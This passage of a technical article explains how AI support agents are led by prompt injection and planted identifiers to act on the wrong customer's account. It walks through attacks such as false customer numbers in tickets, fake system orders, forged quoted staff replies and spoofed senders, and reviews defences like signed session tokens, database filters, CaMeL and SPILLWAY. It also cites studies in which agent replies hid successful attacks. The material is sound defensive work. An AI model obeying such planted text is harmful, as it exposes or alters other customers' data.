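The results also don't cover Carla's case. Li and colleagues attached permissions to kinds of tools, such as those that write to communication functions, not to individual customers. Carla has permission to use update_email, so a model that applied these labels perfectly would approve the call on Ben's account. All the attacks were in the user's own messages and concerned knowledge questions, so they don't show how the trained models would handle a false statement in a retrieved record.

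Li and colleagues also inserted contradictions into the model's written steps, for example by making it conclude that a valid permission didn't match. The model then refused every time, though it had refused none of the same requests before. This is good evidence that the written steps determine the answer. An attacker, however, would want the model to conclude falsely that the permissions match. The model might follow that conclusion too, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

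Training could still make an agent more useful as a second line of defence. A model that compares the names on two records can stop and ask Carla which customer she means, while a database check can only return an error. Fewer attacks would then reach the server, but the shop should still be safe when the model fails to ask.

### A runtime check based on ownership

Many companies run software they didn't write and can't easily change, so they can't add a missing check to each tool. BACGUARD puts the check in a proxy, a program that receives each request before the application does. The proxy takes the user's identity from the login data and finds the requested object's owner by joining tables in the database, so a claim of ownership in the request has no effect. It then decides whether the user may perform the requested action on that object.

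Ndebugre tested the proxy on six web applications, three deliberately vulnerable and three with known flaws. In the most detailed test, attacks on an unprotected application succeeded 98% of the time. A conventional web application firewall, which looks for suspicious patterns in requests, blocked 40% of the attacks and 25% of the legitimate requests. A single language model acting as the guard blocked 83% of attacks and 7.9% of legitimate requests. The full system, which decides most cases with fixed rules and uses a language model for the rest, blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 810 legitimate requests.

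The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so they are better evidence of the system's consistency than of its ability to handle new attacks. Ndebugre also tested the system on a seventh application not used to develop it. The system blocked all five attempts to read other users' vehicle locations and allowed the one legitimate request. In a separate run, it blocked none of 1,732 ordinary requests.

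The language model contributed little to these decisions. In the tests, the fixed rules stopped every attack visible in the request. The language model caught one case they missed, in which an application's response contained another user's data. Open Policy Agent, a standard tool for applying access rules, made the same decisions about requests when Ndebugre supplied it with the same facts, but getting those facts is the hard part.

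Ownership alone often doesn't determine who may see a record. In one set of constructed cases, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate accesses. Kanboard users can share a task with a colleague, and in the vehicle application both the owner and the assigned mechanic may read a report. BACGUARD handles these cases by following several relationships in the database. When the meaning of those relationships is unclear, it makes no decision and leaves it to the application or to further review.

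The system therefore depends on who can write those relationships. Ndebugre assumes that the database records ownership and membership accurately. In the shop, though, Ana can enter Ben's number in her own linked_account field. If the proxy treats that field as evidence of a shared household, it will let her read Ben's orders. To prevent this, the shop would have to require Ben's consent before the proxy accepts the link.

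When the proxy runs on fixed rules alone, by default it lets through requests to parts of the application that it doesn't recognise, to avoid breaking harmless functions. A tool that the shop added last week might therefore run unchecked. Operators can choose to block unknown requests instead, but this causes some false alarms. If the proxy can't read the database, it can still verify who the user is, but it generally can't tell who owns what.

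Ndebugre tested requests from web users but not tool calls from agents. The method should also work in Ana's chat if the proxy receives her identity with each call. It would offer less protection in Carla's case. In Ndebugre's worked example, the proxy blocks a caller who is neither the owner nor an administrator. Carla doesn't own Ben's account, so the shop would have to give her access through her role, and the proxy would then allow the call on C-2077.

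### What a person has to see

The shop could also ask Carla to confirm each change before the software makes it. She knows she is working on Ana's ticket, so she can catch the wrong customer if the screen makes the error visible. A confirmation box that reads "Update customer email address" doesn't reveal it, because the description is accurate and she was expecting that action.

A useful confirmation screen would look more like this:

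| | Ticket | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ana, C-1041 | **Ben, C-2077** |
| Email address now | ana@example.com | ben@example.com |
| Email address afterwards | | ana.new@example.com |

The names matter more than the numbers, because few people will notice that three digits have changed. Showing the old address next to the new one gives Carla another chance to spot the problem. The shop's software should fill in the screen from the database and the exact arguments of the call. If the model writes the summary instead, Ana's text can influence it too, and the screen might describe C-2077 as Ana's merged account.

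When the false value is in Ben's own session, the change applies to the right customer and only the new address is wrong. Ben needs to see the whole address before the change takes effect. For a refund, he needs to see the recipient's name as well as the amount.

Reading data needs a different safeguard, because nobody will approve every lookup and Carla is allowed to open Ben's orders anyway. The harm happens when a reply containing Ben's data goes to Ana, so the screen for sending the reply should show the recipient's name next to the name of each customer whose data it contains.

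How often staff must confirm a change also matters. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical shop, with 10,000 tickets a day, all 50 tickets containing a planted value make the agent request a change to another customer's account. If 3,000 tickets a day lead to a change and staff confirm all of them, one confirmation in 60 is an attack. If staff confirm only changes where the customer in the tool call differs from the customer on the ticket, and this happens for honest reasons 100 times a day, there are 150 confirmations and one in three is an attack. Staff are far more likely to read warnings when a third of them are correct.

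If nobody confirms the change beforehand, the user depends on the agent's final reply to learn what happened. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often that reply reveals a successful attack. They ran 949 combinations of user task and planted task in AgentDojo, and had GPT-4o judge whether the reply gave any sign of the attacker's action. The table shows their results for the most effective of the existing attacks at staying hidden, without any defence:

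| Model | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded and the reply didn't reveal it | Share of successes that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |

At least half of the successful attacks on each model left no sign in the reply. When Lee and colleagues designed an attack to stay hidden, hidden successes made up a larger share of all trials on every model. Defences reduced successful attacks, in some cases sharply, but some of the attacks that got through still left no sign in the reply.

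All four models are from 2024 or 2025, and the planted tasks asked for something beyond the user's request. Parameter poisoning may be even harder to notice, because the agent has no extra action to mention. It can truthfully report that it has changed the email address. Lee and colleagues also counted a reply as revealing the attack if it mentioned, for instance, the attacker's account number. Ben could read such a reply and still not realise the number was wrong.

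The shop can have its own software report each change instead of relying on the agent's reply. After update_email runs, the software can send Ben's old address a notice with the old and new values and a way to reverse the change. Many companies already do this for changes that customers make themselves. The notice doesn't prevent the change, but it reaches Ben through an inbox that Ana doesn't control.

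## Taking the customer identifier out of the model's control

The checks in Carla's session all examine a customer number that the model has already chosen. The shop can take that choice away from the model by removing customer_id from its tools and having its own software supply the number. With session binding, the four tools change like this:

| Before | After | What the model still supplies |
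|---|---|---|
| get_customer(customer_id) | get_customer() | Nothing |
| list_orders(customer_id) | list_orders() | Nothing |
| update_email(customer_id, new_email) | update_email(new_email) | The new address |
| issue_refund(customer_id, order_id, amount) | issue_refund(order_id, amount) | The order and the amount |

The model can't request Ben's orders through list_orders() because the function has no parameter for his customer number, C-2077. If the model adds a customer number anyway, the server can reject the call as malformed. Ana's note may still lead the model to conclude that her account has moved, but list_orders() will return her own orders.

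### From sign-in to the database

When Ana asks the chat agent about her orders, her identity should travel like this:

1. Ana signs in. The shop's identity service checks her password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from her phone.
2. The service issues a token, a short piece of data that contains her customer number, C-1041, and an expiry time. It signs the token with a private key that no other system holds.
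3. The chat application keeps the token out of the model's context and attaches it to every tool call it sends to the shop's server.
4. The server checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed C-1041 to C-2077, the signature no longer fits and the server refuses the call.
5. The server reads C-1041 from the token and sets it as the customer for this database connection.
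6. The query runs with a filter that admits only rows belonging to C-1041.

The model decides only whether to run list_orders. The server looks up any remaining arguments, such as order_id, only within the customer's own records. If Ana persuades the agent to refund Ben's order, O-7730, the server searches for it among Ana's orders and finds nothing.

Several development tools support this design. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide to a library for building agents, warns that letting the model control a user ID may be a security risk and tells developers to set the value in the application. LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* documents a marker for such arguments. The library leaves a marked argument out of the tool description sent to the model and fills it in when the tool runs. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* documents a similar feature that copies a user ID and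 a tenant ID from the sign-in token.

These features give each tool the right customer identifier, but the tool's author still has to use it in the query. Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* explains how Oracle's product also passes the signed-in user's identity to the database session, where the query itself can read it.

### Five invariants

Baig and colleagues set out five rules for this kind of system, which they call invariants because the rules should hold whatever the model outputs. They developed the rules for a hotel-management system in which each hotel is a tenant. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that runs the system.

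The first invariant is that no tool accepts an argument that selects a tenant. For example, a tool for finding reservations takes a status, a start date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. As an exception, users with several hotels can select one from a list supplied by another tool, and the server checks the selection against their entitlement. But if the model makes that selection, planted text can influence it, and the user has the same problem Carla started with.

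Second, the server takes the user's scope (the tenants whose data the session may reach) only from a verified token. Callers can also claim an identity in a web request's headers, so a proxy in front of the server deletes all such headers. If part of a token's access list is malformed, the server generally refuses the whole token. Skipping the bad entry would reduce someone's access without warning, and staff would probably take it for an ordinary bug. These checks don't help if an administrator has granted access to the wrong hotel, because the server will enforce that permission as granted.

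Third, the software applies the filter in a layer below the tools, so developers can't leave it out. If they had to write the filter by hand in every tool, a system with 30 tools and 20 tables would have up to 600 places to forget it. A query without the filter causes no error and returns other tenants' rows along with the right ones.

The fourth invariant extends the filter to every table that a query joins, such as the hotel system's shared guest register. About two fifths of the table relationships that Baig and colleagues audited crossed from one hotel to another at least once. Their query builder therefore requires the joined row to belong to the same tenant as the main row. It also logs the joined table. Earlier logs named only the main table, so they did not show the source of data leaked through a join.

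The fifth reduces the personal data in tool results. One function masks phone numbers and email addresses in every result and cuts dates of birth to the year. No setting turns it off. In a sample of 500 real records, no complete phone number or email address remained. For the shop, this would limit the damage from Ana's opening attack even if every other defence failed, because the agent would see only part of Ben's address. But the function uses column names to find personal data, so a phone number Ben had typed into a free-text note would probably pass through unmasked.

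### Two places for the filter

The third invariant leaves open where exactly the filter should be. Baig and colleagues compare two options.

In the stronger design, the database enforces the filter. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature called row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, has no such feature, so the developers create views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. Each view contains the filter, and the application's database account can read the views but not the tables underneath.

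The other option is a single application module that every query has to pass through. The module adds the filter and rejects any query that a tool's author has written by hand. This is attractive to a team that doesn't control the database, because the database doesn't have to change. But the application's account can still read everything, so the protection works only as long as all code uses the module.

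| What goes wrong | Filter in the database | Filter in one application module |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's author forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Some code bypasses the usual path | The database refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |

The stronger option also has a gap in MySQL, because the views read the user's scope from a session variable that the application's account can change at any time. SQL Server can make the equivalent value read-only until the connection closes.

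Both options also depend on how the application reuses database connections. Programs usually keep a pool of open connections because opening one is slow. If a connection still carries Ben's scope when the software hands it to Ana's session, she will get Ben's orders even if the query is correct. The hotel system avoids this by opening a new connection for every request, which adds 638 milliseconds each time. Baig and colleagues measured that over a private network link that was probably slower than most shops would have. They now suggest pooling connections and resetting the scope at each handover, but they haven't built this because an error in the reset would cause the leak they want to prevent.

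Fandaqah's production system uses the application module. The researchers tried the database views only on a local copy.

### An experiment with 373 trials

Baig and colleagues also tested how much the missing argument matters. They gave an agent routine hotel work for a user who had access to three hotels and was working in one of them. They counted a trial as a leak if a tool returned any row from another hotel, and they checked this in the server's log rather than the agent's reply.

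They compared three designs:

| Design | Tool | What decides which hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | get_reservations(hotel_id, limit) | The model, among the user's three hotels |
| No parameter | get_reservations(limit) | The session |
| Parameter with a prompt rule | get_reservations(hotel_id, limit) | The model, with an instruction never to retrieve another hotel |

The researchers used four kinds of request and eight model configurations, three of them versions of GPT-5.6. The first kind of request was an ordinary task with no attack. In the second, the user gave a plausible business reason for seeing another hotel's figures. The third added text to the user's message that imitated an order from the system, and the fourth put an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned with a reservation.

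This is how often the parameter design leaked:

| Model | Plausible request | Imitation system order | Guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna together | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

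In the 41 trials with a plausible request, agents attempted 26 reads outside the working hotel, and the server allowed them all. It also allowed all 46 attempts that followed the two kinds of injection. The server's rule guaranteed that it would allow these reads, so the experiment is more informative about how often models attempt them.

The plausible requests weren't clearly attacks, though, because the user was entitled to see all three hotels and asked to compare them. If Carla asked to see Ben's orders next to Ana's to settle a dispute, the shop would probably want its agent to help. So these trials show that the server can't distinguish a wanted lookup from an unwanted one, but they don't show that injection works 63% of the time.

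The guest note is the closest match to Ana's attack, though it contained an instruction rather than a false statement. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it, in 9 of 18 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Claude Opus 5 pointed out the planted text and recommended finding out how it got into the record. A model with no leaks in 13 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 23%.

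GPT-5.4 mini followed the fake system order every time but never followed the guest note, so testing only one kind of injection can be badly misleading.

The design with a prompt rule had no leaks. Baig and colleagues attribute some of these zeros to the interface, which they say refused such reads both in this design and in the one without a parameter. But by their own definition, this design used the same tool and server check as the parameter design, which allowed every attempt, so the models must have declined to try. Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 plausible-request trials without the rule and in none of 18 with it, which is decent evidence for including such a rule. However, the researchers tested the rule only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted both kinds of injection without it, and not on the two models that had followed injections most often.

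With the parameter removed, the agent never read another hotel's data through the tool. In 12 of the 56 trials with a plausible request, however, it obtained another hotel's rows by altering unprotected data that recorded its scope. Removing the parameter is therefore not enough. The scope also has to be tamper-proof, which is the purpose of the signed token, and the agent shouldn't have write access to anything that determines it. The test setup had no signed token, but the production system uses one. The production system refused all seven kinds of missing, forged or altered credentials that the researchers sent, though they didn't test whether it accepts a valid one.

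The work is a preprint by one team, most of whom work for the company whose system they evaluated. They offer the code and sanitized data on request. Some models had very few trials, with only one per request type for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 in the parameter design. The experiment also tested only reading data, not changing it, as when an agent updates an email address. These limits cast little doubt on the main point, which follows from the design of the interface, but the rates for individual models are rough.

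### What the filter costs

A database can easily filter for one customer if it has the right index, a sorted structure that leads straight to the matching rows. In the hotel system, hand-written queries for a single hotel took 7 to 19 milliseconds. Filtering is harder for users who have several hotels, because the database then has to test each row against a list.

If a system stores the list in the database session and uses a function to check each row's hotel against it, the database has to run that function on every row and can't use the index to skip any. For a user with three hotels, one such query took 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it so that the database turns the list into a small temporary table and looks up each hotel through the index. The new query returned the same result in 101 milliseconds.

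The rewrite depends on an index on the hotel column. About a fifth of the hotel system's permitted tables had no such index, so every method read all their rows. One old table stored hotel numbers as text, while the filter supplied them as integers. The database had to convert each value before comparing it, so it couldn't use the index until the developers matched the types.

The rewrite also works only with the database views. The application module, which the production system uses, puts the list of hotels directly into each query. It coped well with short lists and badly with longer ones:

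| Hotels in the user's entitlement | Application module | Query form used by the views |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

As the list of hotels in a query grew from 10 to 15, the database switched to an index that identifies deleted rows and began reading far more of the table. Baig and colleagues believe that an index covering both the hotel and the deletion marker would fix this. It should also remove most of the time the module adds to queries with short lists, because excluding deleted rows accounted for 346 of the 387 milliseconds it added to a three-hotel query. They couldn't test this because their copy of the database was read-only.

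Missing data can also make the agent's answers wrong. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. Hiding these rows is safer than exposing them, but an agent that counts rows in that table will report far too few.

### Staff who serve many customers

Removing customer_id alone doesn't protect Ben from Carla's assistant. If list_orders() filters only by what Carla is allowed to access, it will return the orders of all 50,000 customers, which is worse than before. In the hotel experiment, the session specified the one hotel the agent was working in. The production filter admits every hotel the user may access, so the experiment tested a narrower scope than the system it was meant to support. The shop has to limit Carla's session to one customer before the agent starts work, and it can't let the model choose that customer.

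The simplest way is to let Carla's click on Ana's ticket set the customer, as it does on an ordinary staff screen. If a customer phones and there is no ticket yet, Carla can search by name. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which the software finds the possible matches, removes any that the employee may not access, and displays the rest with sanitized labels. The software queries the customer's data only after the employee selects a match.

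Ahmed tested a staged agent with such a step, along with several other checks, on 21 questions about invented company data. It had no authorization violations, compared with seven for an agent that turned each question straight into a query. The second agent had no access checks, so this was an easy comparison. Both agents also received the correct interpretation of each question, so the test doesn't show what happens when planted text distorts the interpretation.

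Carla's choice then has to reach the server in a form that the agent can't change. When she opens the ticket, the identity service can issue a second token, valid only for this case:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Employee | Carla |
| Ticket | T-3120 |
| Customer | C-1041 |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, change email address |
| Expires | In 30 minutes |

The server accepts a call only if Carla may access the customer and the token names that customer. At the earlier figure of ten rows per customer, a successful injection can then reach ten rows instead of 500,000. Because the token names only one customer, it also avoids most of the problems of filtering by a list. In the hotel system, a token listing 1,000 hotels took up 3.9 kB, and the practical limit was about 7 kB. At that rate, a token listing Carla's 50,000 customers would take up about 200 kB.

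The agent must not be able to request a new case token by ticket number. If it could, Ana would only have to write Ben's ticket number in her own ticket, and the model could use it by mistake, just as it could use the wrong customer identifier. The shop has to issue the token only when Carla clicks on a ticket. If she needs both accounts, she can open Ben's ticket in a second session, and the shop can log that she did.

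Some tasks, such as merging accounts, need two customers in one session. For these, the shop could use handles, which are random strings that the server creates to stand for customers. The server keeps a private list of which customer each handle stands for, and the model passes the handle back as an argument. Ana can write C-2077 in her note because customer numbers are short and appear on invoices. The server won't create the handle until Carla opens a merge case next week, so Ana can't copy it into her note, and if it has 128 random bits, she can't guess it either.

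A change in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, is making handles more common. According to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the 28 July version removed the protocol's own sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, which is passed as an ordinary tool argument. The protocol's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends this approach. Each request still carries an identity, but in the announcement's example it names the application rather than the person using it, so the shop must also send Ana's or Carla's token.

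Akamai welcomes the end of attacks on protocol sessions but warns that state managed by applications could expose customer data if developers don't secure it. Backslash Security points out that the model can see handles and that nothing in the protocol ties them to a user. Both companies sell security products, but the concern is reasonable. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a chatbot that let anyone, even without an account, read other people's private conversations by changing the conversation number.

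A handle should therefore work only with the token of the person the server created it for, and it should expire when the case closes. Even then, the session in the merge case contains valid handles for both Ana and Ben, so planted text can still cause the model to use the wrong one. Carla would need to confirm any change in such a session.

The confused deputy section of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a flaw in how users give consent when one service connects to another. A developer who follows it still has to decide which customer a tool call may specify.

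### When the sign-in is wrong

Session binding makes the system depend on the sign-in. If Ana can sign in as Ben, list_orders() will return Ben's orders to her, even though the token, the server and the database filter all work as designed.

ServiceNow had a flaw of this kind in 2025, which AppOmni found and named BodySnatcher. ServiceNow lets outside chat services connect to its agents. Each service proved its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then linked the person chatting to a user account. But the secret was the same for every company that used the affected software, and ServiceNow needed only an email address to link the account. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore talk to the agents as that administrator.

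Aaron Costello of AppOmni showed that this was enough to make an agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but it was asking the attacker, who could confirm. No access check on the agent's calls would have helped, because the administrator was allowed to do everything the agent did.

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secrets and removing the powerful agent he had used. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed in January. CyberScoop reports that the flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that ServiceNow said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the fix. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when a chat service links a person to an account. It adds that the script that creates the link must also carry out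 the check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes similar problems in customer-service agents at other companies. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends by testing AI agents through programmes that pay researchers for reporting security flaws. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs such programmes. The article shows that these flaws exist in real products, but not how common they are, because it names few of the companies and doesn't report how many agents resisted attack.

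Email was the weakest channel. Some agents identified a customer by the sender's address, which anyone can fake. Mail systems check for faked addresses, but a message can contain more than one sender address. In one attack, the mail system verified the attacker's address while the agent looked up the account for a different address in the same message. Even a message from the customer's own mailbox may not express the customer's wishes, because an out-of-office reply can repeat text the attacker sent. A shop could let customers open tickets by email but require them to sign in before the agent reads or changes anything on their accounts.

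One-time codes helped less than they should have. One agent limited guesses for each email address but counted different spellings of the same address separately, which gave an attacker extra attempts. Telephone systems often had weaker checks than the chat. Some trusted the caller's number, which callers can fake, and others asked for information that was easy to guess. In one case, an attacker could take over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number. Because all of a shop's channels lead to the same account, an attacker can use whichever one has the weakest checks.

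In another of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's cases, the attacker signed in under his own name and still received someone else's profile. He had registered an email address with a second address hidden inside it. The mail system ignored the hidden address, but the agent copied the whole string into a request to another system, which looked up the hidden address instead. The sign-in had worked, but the software then identified him by text he had typed himself. A server avoids this by using the customer number from the token at every later step.

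They also describe an attack that sign-in can't stop, because sign-in can confirm who sent an email but not who wrote the text quoted in it. A customer forges an earlier reply from the company's staff and includes it in an email as quoted text. The support software displays the quoted lines as a real message from a colleague, and the agent treats them as approval for a $4,200 refund.

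## Checking where each argument came from

Session binding and case tokens determine whose account the agent acts on, but the model still fills in new_email, order_id and amount. If the shop lets customers choose a bank account for refunds, the model fills in that account too.

The shop can shorten this list by having its software take the amount from the order system and send the refund to the card used for the order. The server looks up order_id only among the customer's own orders, so a false order number can at worst lead to a refund for the wrong one of Ben's purchases. A new email address is harder to check, because usually no other system holds it before the customer asks for the change.

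The address ana.new@example.com is correct on Ana's account but dangerous on Ben's, so a provenance check looks at where the value came from and how it reached the tool call. In the customer chat, a simple version needs only a few lines of code. The software accepts a new address only if the signed-in customer typed that exact string, so Ana's gift message can't change Ben's address. But the rule also blocks the change when Ben asks the agent to use the address from his last order. It also fails when Carla types "sort out this ticket" and expects the agent to find the address in Ana's description.

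CaMeL, SPILLWAY and AuthorityFlow are three attempts to allow such requests without letting planted text choose the value.

### Planning before the agent reads anything

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a model writes a program from the user's request before the agent opens any record. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on CaMeL, explain the general design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

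Suppose Ben asks the agent to change his email address to the one in his last ticket. The planning model sees his request and the tool descriptions, and writes something like this:

```
ticket = get_last_ticket()
address = extract("the new email address", ticket)
update_email(address)
```

The extract step calls a second model, which can read the ticket but can't use tools. Its answer goes into the variable "address", which the planning model can pass on without ever seeing the value. A program called an interpreter runs the plan's code line by line and records which data each variable came from.

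Text in the ticket can't add a refund or a second lookup, because the program contains neither, but it can still make the second model return the wrong address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can influence the arguments even when the sequence of actions is fixed, so the interpreter also needs a policy for each tool. The shop's policy for update_email might accept an address from a ticket that Ben filed from his own login, but not from one that Ana filed.

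Two papers disagree about whether CaMeL can check each argument separately. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that it judges each tool call as a whole, so it can't let a web page fill in an email's body while keeping it out of the recipient field. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list CaMeL among the systems that track individual parameters. Fan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, PACT, which gives each argument a role, such as "target" or "content", and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest models they tested and completed 38% to 46% of tasks, which they report is 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

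Planning first prevents the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. If Carla asks it to sort out a ticket, the planner has almost no information to work from, because only the ticket shows whether Ana wants a refund or a new email address. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *DRIFT* that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. On AgentDojo, it used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

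DRIFT begins with a plan and a checklist of arguments for each call, but it allows changes along the way. It generally lets the agent depart from the plan to read something. If a departure would change data or contact someone, a model judges whether the action fits the user's request. Another component checks tool results and removes instructions that conflict with that request. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the plan alone cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but it also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 63.6% to 43.2%. The full system let 1.4% of attacks through and completed 57.3% of ordinary tasks.

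The exception for reading is risky in Carla's assistant. Li and colleagues reason that a read does no direct harm to the user, which is true of someone opening their own inbox. But if Ana's ticket makes the agent open Ben's record, the agent has fetched data that Ana should never receive, and she will see it if the agent includes it in its reply.

### Looking the target up

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) keep the ordinary agent loop and check where each action goes. They build on the observation that tools usually return identities in typed fields, such as an email's sender, while planted instructions arrive in free text.

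The check works like this:

1. When a read-only tool returns a result, the software copies the identities in its typed fields into an index. It does this before turning the result into text for the model.
2. When the agent requests an action that changes something, the software picks out the target arguments, such as a recipient or an account.
3. It looks for target values that appear in tool output but not in the user's request. The user has already named the others.
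4. It admits the call if every such value is in the index and none of them also appears in free text.

If X is the set of target values from step 3, I is the index and F is all the free text the tools have returned, the lookup admits the call when:

x ∈ I and x ∉ F, for every x in X

A value found in neither the request nor any tool output, such as an address the model made up, fails a separate check.

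A refused call can still go ahead in two ways. Fixed delegation rules allow some targets that the user named indirectly, for example when the request points to a particular source that contains the exact address. Otherwise, a small local model may allow the call, but only if it finds both that the request implies this target and that the user wanted this action and content. Some refusals are final, such as a refusal to give workspace access to a person the user didn't name.

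SPILLWAY also has a sanitizer, a set of fixed rules that remove likely instructions from tool results before the agent's model reads them. The software keeps a copy of what it removed, and the local model is not allowed to approve a target that appears in that copy. Lim and colleagues found that without the sanitizer, the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

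### C-2077 in the lookup

Suppose Carla's assistant still has the old tools, in which the model supplies customer_id. The shop has configured SPILLWAY to treat customer numbers as targets and has specified which typed fields contain them. Carla asks the agent to handle ticket T-3120. The agent opens the ticket, and C-1041 enters the index from the typed customer field.

Ana has several ways to get the agent to call update_email on Ben's account:

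| What Ana does | What the agent does first | C-2077 in the index? | C-2077 in free text? | Lookup's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes C-2077 in her ticket | Nothing more | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Writes C-2077 in her ticket | Calls get_customer(C-2077) | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Writes only Ben's order number, O-7730 | Calls find_customer(O-7730) | No | No | Refuses |
| Enters C-2077 in her linked_account field | Calls get_customer(C-1041) after Carla has named that number | Yes | No | Admits |

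In the second row, get_customer returns Ben's genuine record, with C-2077 in a typed field. An index that accepted every typed value would now contain that number, and Ana could get any number approved by having the agent look it up first. SPILLWAY prevents this with a further rule that a read adds nothing to the index if its own argument came from tool output rather than the user's request.

The third row shows why this rule is necessary. Ana never writes C-2077, so the condition about free text doesn't help. The order system returns the number in a typed field, but only because the agent looked up an order that Ana had named.

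The same rule can also block legitimate actions. C-1041 also came from tool output, because Carla named only the ticket. If the agent looks up Ana's record with that number, the email address in the record doesn't enter the index, and a message to that address needs a delegation rule or the local model's approval. The free-text condition can cause a similar problem, because many customers quote their own number in a ticket. If Ana writes C-1041 in hers, the lookup will block changes even to the right account.

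Ana's legitimate new address has a similar problem because it appears only in her description. The shop could add a "new email address" box to its contact form so that the value arrives in a typed field. That would be reasonable if the session already limits the change to the submitter's account.

SPILLWAY's lookup applies only to actions with side effects, so it would stop the agent from changing Ben's email address but not from opening his record or listing his orders. The reply containing those orders would go to Ana, the correct recipient for her own ticket. Lim and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the content of a message to a legitimate target. The shop still needs a case token that restricts reading to one customer.

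### Typed fields that customers can edit

In the last row of the table, Carla asks the agent to update the email address for everyone in C-1041's household. She named C-1041 herself, so the values in Ana's record can enter the index, including C-2077, which Ana typed into the linked_account field. The lookup then allows a change to Ben's account. A field's type specifies what kind of value it holds but not who wrote it, so the shop should keep linked_account out of the index until Ben has confirmed the link.

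An email's sender field has the same weakness, because an attacker who writes from her own address controls what it contains. Lim and colleagues tested this by making the attacker the sender of the emails that carried the planted text. SPILLWAY blocked every attack in 126 combinations of user task and attack. However, only one of those attacks worked against an agent with no defence, so the test was unlikely to expose a weakness in SPILLWAY.

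The check stopped that one attack because the planted text repeated the attacker's address. An attacker who left her address out of the text and asked for a reply would satisfy both conditions, since her address would be in the index and not in free text. The local model wouldn't examine the call, because it receives only calls that the check refuses.

### SPILLWAY's results on AgentDojo

Lim and colleagues ran SPILLWAY and several other defences on AgentDojo with three models, GPT-4o-mini and two open Qwen models. They used the benchmark's standard attack, a planted instruction. This table averages the results over the three models and four settings:

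| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |

ROPE's design is the closest to SPILLWAY's, but ROPE uses a model to decide which sources each task may use. Its results improved when Claude Opus 4.8 made this decision instead of the small agent models, although some attacks still succeeded.

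None of the 2,847 attacks on agents with SPILLWAY succeeded, and the agents did ordinary work almost as well as without it. Under attack, they completed more tasks than undefended agents, because the sanitizer often removed text that would have distracted them.

The sanitizer had an advantage in this test because one of its rules removes text in the exact format of AgentDojo's standard attack. The result of zero successful attacks doesn't depend on that rule, since the lookup and its fixed rules stopped every attack without the sanitizer when tested with one of the Qwen models. The rule matters more for the number of tasks completed, which could be lower when attackers use other formats.

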